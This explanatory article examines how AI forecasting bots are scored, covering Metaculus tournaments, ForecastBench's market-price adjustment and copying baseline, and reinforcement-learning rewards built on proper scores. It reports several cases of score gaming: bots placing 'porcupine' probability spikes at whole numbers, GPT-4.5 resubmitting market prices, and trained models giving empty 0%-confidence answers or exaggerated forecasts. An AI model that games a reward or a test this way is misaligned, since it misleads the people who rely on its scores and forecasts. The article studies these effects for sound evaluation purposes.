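After each season, Metaculus surveys developers about how they built their bots. If ranking improves bots by showing developers which methods succeed, the surveys should show that some methods are reliably associated with high scores.

Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compares 33 features of bots with their average scores in spring 2026, using 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions. No feature had a statistically significant link with the score after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Before the correction, four features had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.42, and hours of development had a correlation of 0.32.

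The methods associated with higher scores in fall 2025 weren't associated with them in the spring either. Among the fall prize winners, scores had a correlation of 0.48 with capping forecasts to avoid extreme probabilities, and 0.38 with explicitly calculating how often similar events had happened in the past. In the spring survey, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.02. The two surveys compared different groups, but the fall winners' success might well have come from luck rather than from methods a developer could copy.

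The spring survey comes closest to testing whether feedback helps. Metaculus gives developers quick results through MiniBench, a small tournament it runs every two weeks. Developers who used MiniBench to design their bots did no better in the main tournament than those who didn't (the correlation was −0.07). Neither did developers who entered more successive versions of their bot during the season. These are weak tests. With 37 bots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.26, and developers with struggling bots may look for feedback more often, which could hide a benefit.

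Developers' accounts suggest that scores help most when they reveal a fault in the program. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring 2026, traced a loss of 80 points on one question to a mistake about units, and a loss of about 150 points to ten questions that the bot had missed. Scores are less helpful for choosing a strategy, because a few weeks of results are noisy. One developer gave up on multiple-choice questions after about two weeks of poor scores, but later thought the bot had been doing reasonably well on them.

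Metaculus ran into a similar problem when it tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to match the consensus of the site's human forecasters, which is available long before the outcomes. The new prompt matched the consensus more closely than the standard prompt did, but it averaged only 2.8 points per question in the live tournament of fall 2025, compared with 4.7 for the standard prompt.

### How much credit can the ranking take?

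The ranking explains little of the improvement in the models, because AI companies build them for many purposes and forecasting tournaments are a tiny part of their market. It more plausibly explains improvements in the scaffolding, since many developers presumably built their bots to compete. Seven of the top ten in spring 2026 were hobbyists. But companies such as Preseen also sell forecasts, so they would have had a reason to improve their systems anyway.

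Developers got scores, publicity and prize money together, so any improvement the tournaments caused may be due to the prizes rather than the rankings. The prize pool grew from $30,000 in mid-2025 to $50,000 in spring 2026, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the total for all its bot contests at $175,000 a year.

Choosing from the larger field would have produced a better team even if no bot had improved. If skill followed a bell curve and the rankings measured it perfectly, the ten best of 96 bots would average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the ten best of 173 would average 2.00. This gain counts in the contest's favor if the contest attracted the new entrants.

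The questions and conditions also changed. In mid-2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, compared with 67% in spring 2026. The professionals got three days per question instead of two, which should have made them harder to beat.

A few developers have also raised their scores without making better forecasts. Suppose a question asks how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. If Metaculus treats the scale as continuous, a forecast scores higher when its probability density is higher at the correct value. The answer must be a whole number, so a bot can put all its probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers. If the spikes cover a fifth of the scale, the density there is five times that of a smooth curve, and its natural logarithm is 1.6 higher. Such a forecast is honest, but readers learn nothing new about aircraft deliveries from it. People can't easily do the same because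 they have to enter their forecasts by hand.

Metaculus calls these "porcupine" distributions and converts the questions to a whole-number format when it discovers the problem. The bots' scores on numeric questions rose from −23.2 to +3.5 between mid-2025 and spring 2026. If Metaculus missed any affected questions, those scores would be somewhat too high. The trick can't explain the gain on yes-or-no questions.

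The tournaments provide much better evidence that keeping score helps people choose a forecaster. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the top ten scored −0.26. A reader who knew the bots' results could therefore have got much better forecasts than one who treated all bots alike. Metaculus could provide this benefit without naming bots or awarding prizes, by publishing only the top ten's combined forecast.

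Metaculus could test whether publicity improves the bots themselves by listing only a random half of the developers by name, while scoring and paying everyone alike. With about 110 outside developers, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation in their scores, but would probably miss a smaller one.

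## How much of an AI forecaster's score comes from copying the market?

Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but ForecastBench gives AI systems a market price for half of its questions. A system can therefore score well by copying that price. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on these questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the market price.

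### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data. One asked whether riots in the Philippines would rise above their recent average. The other half are market questions from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. (Metaculus collects forecasts rather than trades, but the Institute treats its crowd forecast as a market price.)

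ForecastBench picks its questions ten days before forecasts are due and records each market's price that day. AI teams get the questions on the due date and have 24 hours to answer. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, invites teams to use any forecasting method, so a system can also look up the latest price. Market questions make up half of the overall score, and dataset questions make up the other half.

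*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original rules, which favored copying more than the later ones. If a system skipped a market question, the organizers gave it the crowd's forecast, because they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage by scraping the platforms' websites. They also scored unresolved questions by the squared gap between the system's forecast and the crowd's latest forecast. If the price stayed at 30%, a system that had copied it got a perfect provisional score of 0, while one that had forecast 50% got 0.04, although nobody yet knew which forecast was better. Paleka and colleagues warned that a system could match this standard by looking up the crowd's forecast.

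*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, uses 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to work out what ForecastBench's market scores measure. It reports that ForecastBench now fills in missing forecasts with 50%.

### How the humans' score fell without a new forecast

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered none of the same ones, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. On each market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date. On the 57 of the superforecasters' market questions that have resolved, their median forecast had an average squared error of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173 (lower is better). Dataset questions have no market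 price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

For market questions, ForecastBench then adds C, the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, and converts the sum into the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + adjusted score)).

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that the index differs from the percentage of forecasts that were right, because someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would always be on the right side of 50% but would score only 51. In March 2026 they withdrew their claim that the index is strictly proper.

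The April indexes below come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and the other figures are from Dominus or follow from the formula.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system's Brier Index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

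The superforecasters lost 4.7 points even though their forecasts and adjusted score did not change. The loss came from C, which rose because the pool of resolved questions had become harder for the market to predict.

The AI systems did improve. The best AI index in April, 75.8, meant an adjusted score of about +0.002, slightly worse than the market. With August's C, the same adjusted score would give an index of 71.8. The best AI result therefore rose by almost five points on August's scale, while the published index rose by less than one. Anyone comparing the published indexes would have concluded that the humans got worse and the AI systems hardly changed.

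### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It tested whether the leading AI systems differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, would occur 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

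A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to detect a difference between them. Judging from Dominus's confidence intervals for market questions, the adjusted scores of Cassi's system and the superforecasters would have to differ by about 0.024 to be significantly different at the 5% level. The superforecasters beat the market by only 0.017, so an AI system that merely matched the market could easily show no significant difference from them on these questions.

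The Institute acknowledged that the results fit parity better than an AI lead and that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected mainly to the age of the human scores. It also argued that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", with little chance to update their forecasts.

That description is partly unfair. Karger and colleagues had 39 superforecasters answer 20 questions each over nine days. About halfway through, they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. But each question received only eight forecasts on average, and Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16 people. The superforecasters also couldn't revise their forecasts after the nine days. They might well have done better under their usual conditions.

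A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* raised the opposite objection, that comparing a single model with a group's median was unfair. The objection matters less for the current leaders, since Cassi's system also combines several forecasts.

The old human scores may overstate how well superforecasters would do against today's market. By ForecastBench's scoring, they beat the market by 0.017 on market questions, but that was in July 2024. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders use AI, the same people might find the market harder to beat now. Finding out would require new human forecasts.

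The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On November 19, after talking to people at the Institute, Alexander still cited the July post as evidence of parity. The summer tournament that Wilson describes did use new human forecasts, and its professionals and best bots were nearly equal.

Other claims of parity rest on weaker tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of such claims, lists a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. The overview treats such results as inconclusive and recommends live tournaments. A system tested on old questions may come across news or market prices from after the forecast date.

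### What would a copier score?

A system that submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of zero, because ForecastBench would subtract the same number from itself. With August's C, its Brier Index would be 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older, and its average Brier score is about 0.0076 worse. Adding that difference to C gives an index of 70.93, which is the copying baseline, or the score for resubmitting the price in the prompt without forecasting.

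| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, but the models still scored lower than they would have by copying it.

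Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, by repeatedly resampling the questions. After a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the market, with one-sided p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

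Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might have had no real advantage or disadvantage. About two of those would seem to beat the market by chance, and that is how many entries seemed to beat it, so the correction is necessary. To pass the corrected test alone, an entry would have needed a p-value below 0.0001.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are still fair for the superforecasters and Cassi's system, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom researchers chose for their records in earlier tournaments. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Institute singled it out for ranking high on much of the same data. The system's p-value of 0.004 therefore overstates the evidence that it can beat the market.

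### Do the figures hold up?

Nobody knows who Dominus is, so the figures are worth checking. The index formula matches the one Kučinskas and colleagues published, and Bastani and colleagues confirm that ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score. Putting C and the adjusted scores into the formula gives the published indexes of 75.6 and 76.6. Good Judgment independently reported the superforecasters' earlier score of 80.3 in an April post.

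Dominus says that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, but the test compares them with the newer price from the due date. A system that copied the older price perfectly would score about 0.008 behind the newer one and could be among the 442. It is fairer to say that 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) scored no higher than the copying baseline.

Seeing the price also helps some models more than others. In the 2024 results of Karger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.107 on market questions with the price and 0.133 without it. That is a difference of about 4 points on the index, compared with more than 16 in Dominus's figures. Claude was the best model in the 2024 study, which scored unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast, while Dominus's figures are medians across many models. So the score of 51.5 isn't necessarily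 typical of the best AI systems, especially those that can search the web.

Dominus also checked whether the difficulty adjustment favors forecasters who get certain kinds of questions. The average entry did better relative to the market when the price was close to 50%, so a forecaster with many such questions could look too good. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would only change their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

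These checks support the copying baseline itself, but the counts of entries and the comparison with and without the price come from Dominus's own calculations. The article links to the code for repeating them.

### Does a forecast close to the price prove copying?

A high correlation with market prices is weak evidence that a forecaster copied them. Suppose the market puts half of the events at 2% and half at 98%. A forecaster who has never seen the prices says 10% for the first group and 90% for the second. The correlation between the forecasts and the prices is 1, even though every forecast differs from the price by 8 points.

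Forecasts very close to the market price are more suspicious, but a forecaster can also reach them independently. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If the market gives a politician a 1% chance of becoming president next month, any sensible forecaster will say something similar. One anonymous entry, red-lizard, was within half a point of the market on 67% of questions. It might have copied the prices, looked up newer ones or reached many of the same obvious conclusions.

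GPT-4.5 is a stronger case, because it often submitted exactly the market price in its prompt. The paired runs of ForecastBench's own models are even better evidence, because only the price changed within each pair. They prove that the price influenced the forecasts, but not that the models copied it, since a model that used the price as one piece of evidence among several would also improve. Outside teams' entries have no paired runs, so their dependence on the market is harder to measure.

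*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports Cassi's description of its method. An earlier version of Cassi's system made a forecast from news and several language models, then compared it with the market price. If the two differed a lot, a language model could review and adjust the forecast. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. If that was the overall score, half of which comes from market questions, the improvement on those questions alone was nearly 0.02. The current system's advantage over the market is 0.022, so much of its score may depend on knowing the price.

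According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system that the Financial Times tested on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions did about as well as the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who gave a rate cut in September 2025 a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. But if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.006 better. One correct forecast can't show whether they knew more than the market or were overconfident but happened to be right.

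The superforecasters in ForecastBench could also see market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score shows that people can start from the price and still improve on it.

### When does following the market add nothing?

A forecaster who wants to be accurate should give weight to a good market price, even with no reputation to protect. Suppose the price typically misses the true probability by 8 percentage points, an AI system's own estimate misses by 16, and the two errors are unrelated. The best combination gives 80% of the weight to the price and reduces the typical error to 7.2 points. A system that follows this rule is forecasting well, even though it will usually stay close to the market. ForecastBench's own models would have done better if they had given the price more weight.

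A forecast copied from the market may be of little use to a reader who already knows the price. It is also poor evidence of how the system would do on questions without a market, such as whether a company's supplier will deliver on time. Tests in which the system had no price to follow are better evidence for those questions. The Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the ForecastBench leaderboard that keeps prices out of the prompts, which would make such results harder to find.

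A forecaster can score worse than the market and still add information. Suppose the market gives 100 events a 50% chance each. An overconfident forecaster says 95% for 50 of them, of which 35 happen, and 5% for the other 50, of which 15 happen. Her Brier score is 0.273, worse than the 0.25 that the market and anyone copying it would get. But she gives readers information that a copier doesn't, and a reader who learns to treat her 95% as 70% and her 5% as 30% can score 0.21.

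*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much information AI forecasts add beyond the market price on ForecastBench's market questions. It fitted a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then added an AI model's forecast and calculated how much the logarithmic score improved. Over 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, the average gain was about 0.001 after a correction for small samples. This raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about a tenth of a percent, so 50% would become 50.05%. The gain didn't grow as newer models came out.

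The same method gave superforecasters a gain of about 0.09, enough to turn 50% into about 55%, but that figure comes from one round and 23 people, so its exact size is uncertain. Vaticinus Research also develops its own forecasting systems. The result for AI models is an average over ForecastBench's standard runs, so a specialized system such as Cassi's could still add more. Systems from outside teams that do their own research seemed to add slightly more, but the evidence was fragile.

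Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks should show a system the crowd's forecasts and measure how much it improves on them. This would show how much of a score could have come from copying the market. But, as Vaticinus Research points out, subtracting the market's score from everyone's doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions. The best copier would still rank above the overconfident forecaster who knows something new. Paleka and colleagues also suggest testing whether systems can make money on live prediction markets, where agreeing with the price earns nothing.

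### What if many AI systems follow the same price?

If every system gives most of its weight to the same market price, the average of their forecasts keeps most of that price's error, however many systems there are.

The table extends the earlier example to 20 AI systems and shows typical errors in percentage points. The last column covers the case where half of the variance in the systems' own errors is common to all of them, as might happen if they use similar models and read the same web pages.

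| Forecasts | One system | Average of 20, unrelated errors | Average of 20, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the price | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Each system's best forecast, with 80% of the weight on the price | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Each system's own estimate, without the price | 16.0 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Own estimates, averaged and then combined with the price | 7.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Readers could collect estimates made without the market price and add the price once at the end, instead of having every system include it. If the systems' own errors are unrelated, this would roughly halve the combined forecast's error, from 6.4 to 3.3 points. If the errors are partly shared, it would reduce the error only from 6.8 to 6.6 points. Hiding the price from AI systems is therefore much more useful if they make different errors.

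A crowd of such systems can also create false confidence. If 20 of them forecast about 36%, a reader might see 20 independent forecasts when most of the agreement comes from one market price. The problem may grow as AI systems improve. Vaticinus Research cites Jeddi and colleagues (2026), who argue that better models produce forecasts closer to the human consensus and so add less when combined with human forecasts.

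An organizer could ask each system for one forecast before it sees the market price and another afterwards. Readers could use the second forecast when they want one system's best answer, and average the first forecasts from each when they want to combine many systems. A system that can search the web might find the price anyway, so the organizer would have to block its access to prediction sites or ask questions that no market covers.

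## Does optimising an AI system for the score make its forecasts honest?

A pundit may shade a forecast to protect her reputation, but an AI system need not have that motive. A score affects the system's forecasts when developers act on it, for example by training the system to score higher or by entering whichever of several versions scores best.

Researchers can't easily determine what a language model believes separately from the number it writes, so they can't test its honesty directly. They check its calibration and resolution instead.

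### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most forecasting bots run on general-purpose models that companies trained for other work. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a program grades the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The simplest scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this rule, saying "I don't know" never scores better than guessing. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore one that knows just as much but admits when it is unsure. Of ten popular AI benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know"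 and one gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. The table applies this to the 30% guess.

| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
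|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but that would make guessing worthwhile from 67%.)

A model in a forecasting tournament answers with a probability, so it can express doubt without refusing to answer. But earlier training that rewarded confident guesses may make its probabilities too extreme. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chart doesn't show which part of the training caused the change.

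### Adding a penalty for false confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested right-or-wrong grading directly and compared it with a reward that includes the Brier score. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but they often removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, so that the answer was often uncertain. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

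Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, with answers grouped by confidence. In the third row, the confidence came from a second model trained to predict whether the answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: Brier score | Unfamiliar tasks: right answers | Unfamiliar tasks: calibration error |
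|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced a model that was almost always 90–100% confident. Its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as for a model that gets 63% of answers right and claims certainty every time. This training made calibration worse on the unfamiliar tasks.

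The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. However, a model could achieve most of the improvement in the Brier score without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. A model that was right 63% of the time and always gave 63% as its confidence would score 0.23, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained model's calibration error was still 0.21. The penalty also helped less when Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Qwen3-8B, reducing the HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

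### How a model can cheat a proper score

A proper score gives a model no reason to misstate its confidence in an answer, but the model also chooses the answer. If the reward is only the negative squared difference between confidence and correctness, −(q − c)², the model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it produced empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration was perfect even though its accuracy fell to zero.

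The extra point for a right answer prevents this. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more on average.

The logarithmic score doesn't combine as well with that point. The average reward for an honest answer becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so it beats an honest answer whenever p is below that threshold. In a guessing game that Damani and colleagues designed to be hard, a model trained with the logarithmic version nearly always gave an invalid answer. A model trained with the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't have this problem, but it was slightly less accurate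 and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

A model that forecasts yes-or-no events can't cheat this way because it doesn't choose the event. It can only choose the probability.

### Training on real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², as the only reward, where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and 100,000 program-generated ones. Each Polymarket question came with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. They tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

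| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Some of the gain probably comes from combining seven forecasts, since the first row appears to use one forecast per question. A single forecast from a model trained only on the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. The trained model still scored far worse than the market, but simulated bets against the market price made about $52 in profit on $433 staked, allowing one cent per share for trading costs. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced at 40–60%, so the model's forecasts in that range may have contained some information not reflected in the price.

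Turtel and colleagues also found that a standard training method, GRPO, could undermine a proper score's incentive for honest forecasts. In GRPO, the model writes several forecasts for each question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes forecasts with positive results more likely.

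Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model writes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The table shows the training signal for the 100% forecast.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the group's average | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Before the division, training discourages the exaggerated forecast because its rare failures score very badly. After the division, if there are two forecasts, all that matters is which has the better Brier score. A narrow win then counts as much as a disastrous loss, so training encourages the exaggerated forecast, which usually wins.

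In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of forecasts from the standard method were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the method's division step. Many of the standard method's forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily overconfident, but the model gave 0% to events that were merely unlikely. Damani and colleagues also left out the division.

In a study by Turtel and colleagues, some forecasts came with text that mixed English and Chinese or contained unfinished sentences, because the reward depended only on the final number. The researchers added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced the problem.

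### Questions without a list of answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model names an answer and gives its probability. The researchers had language models write about 745,000 questions from news articles, then filtered them down to 52,183. They compared three rewards on Qwen3-8B:

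- **Accuracy:** c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Brier:** c − (q − c)², the same formula that Damani and colleagues used.
- **Accuracy plus Brier:** 2c − (q − c)².

With the accuracy reward, the model became so overconfident that its average Brier-based score was negative, worse than if it had given every answer a probability of 0%. With the Brier reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The combined reward cut these answers to about 4%, and the model got more answers right than with the Brier reward while scoring equally well on the Brier formula.

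The difference arises because an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 under the Brier reward, barely more than the 0 for "Unknown", but 0.11 under the combined reward. Neither reward gives the model a reason to exaggerate its confidence, because the extra point in the combined reward doesn't depend on q. "Unknown" was an honest answer, but it gave readers no useful information.

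On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier-based score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model many times its size. Its calibration also improved on three general tests of facts and reasoning unrelated to forecasting.

However, the improvement depended on the kind of question used in training. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the model's Brier-based score on such questions from −0.009 to 0.086 (higher is better here), while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The researchers used both kinds to train the final model.

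Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the model's forecasts for events up to 2028 contradicted each other. The main text reports that contradictions fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another after training, but a table in the appendix shows falls of 15% and 4%. The table also shows that the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, missed that total by more after training, with the error rising by 46% and 37% on the two measures. The reward scored each forecast separately, so it did not directly penalize contradictions.

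### Training a model to search

The model in Turtel and colleagues' experiment couldn't choose what to read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the web during training and rewarded its final forecast with 1 − (p − y)². They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones. They hid the market price from the model and used only questions priced between 10% and 90%, which excluded the easiest questions.

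Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model went from submitting forecasts on 79% of questions to nearly 100%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. In a version of the experiment without search, calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.103, so the model could become better calibrated without learning to search.

Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the trained model beat every leading model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.256 to the trained model's 0.254 (lower is better). With 265 questions, a gap of 0.002 means very little, because chance alone could easily move it by 0.009 if the two models typically disagreed by 15 percentage points. Both models also did worse than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The trained model's clearest advantage over Opus was cost, at about 1 cent per question instead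 of 24.

Afifi and colleagues also describe a 2026 project by Jeen et al., which trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 questions. The trained model scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a Metaculus measure. Training added 7 points when the model received research notes prepared in advance, and 3 points when it didn't.

These experiments are good evidence that training on a proper score improves calibration, at least on questions like those used in training. There is less evidence that it improves resolution, and none of the trained models clearly beat the market.

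### Forecasting the grader

A proper score rewards a model for predicting the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. If the grader gets a share η of outcomes wrong at random, an event with probability p appears in the records as having happened with probability

η + (1 − 2η)p.

If 5% of questions are resolved wrongly, a model gets the best expected score by reporting 95% for something certain and 5% for something impossible. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of resolving questions, and show that such errors can make a cautious forecaster score better than an honest one on the logarithmic score.

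Even a correct outcome is weak evidence of how good a single forecast was. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward, and training favors whatever reasoning led to that forecast. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding single outcomes can produce reasoning that only rationalizes them. Good and bad luck should average out over many questions, which is one reason these projects need thousands of them.

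### Entering many versions and keeping the best

Developers can also improve a score without any training, by making many versions of a system and publishing the best result. Suppose every version has an expected Brier score of 0.200, and chance typically moves each version's actual score by 0.010. The table shows the best score a developer can expect. The last column assumes that the versions share three quarters of the variance caused by chance, because they answer the same questions and give similar forecasts.

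| Versions entered | Best score, unrelated luck | Best score, mostly shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 0.187 |

Choosing the best of 100 identical systems could thus lower the published score by 0.025, as much as Turtel and colleagues gained by training.

The effect on rank can be even larger. Suppose ten rivals each enter one system, and all the systems in the contest are equally good. A developer with one entry has a 1 in 11 chance of coming first. With ten entries, the chance rises to 10 in 20, or somewhat less if those entries are very similar.

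This kind of selection can also favor exaggeration, even if the developer trained every version with a proper score. Suppose five cautious versions each have an expected score of 0.200, and chance typically moves their actual scores by 0.005. Five bolder versions have a worse expected score, 0.205, but chance typically moves their scores by 0.020, perhaps because they bet on one outcome across linked questions. If each version's luck is independent, the best cautious score will average about 0.194 and the best bold score about 0.182, so a developer who keeps the top scorer will usually keep a bold version.

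Testing the chosen version on new questions removes the advantage. In the first example, its expected score goes back to 0.200 however many versions the developer tried. Metaculus similarly picks its team of ten bots using questions that the professional forecasters didn't answer. Chandak and colleagues made their design choices on one set of questions and kept their test set aside until the end.

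### When past events give away the answer

Developers can't wait months to find out whether each change helped, so they often test systems on events that have already happened. Such a test, called a backtest, is fair only if the system has no information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways later information reaches the system.

The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only as No. Conversely, a question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only as Yes.

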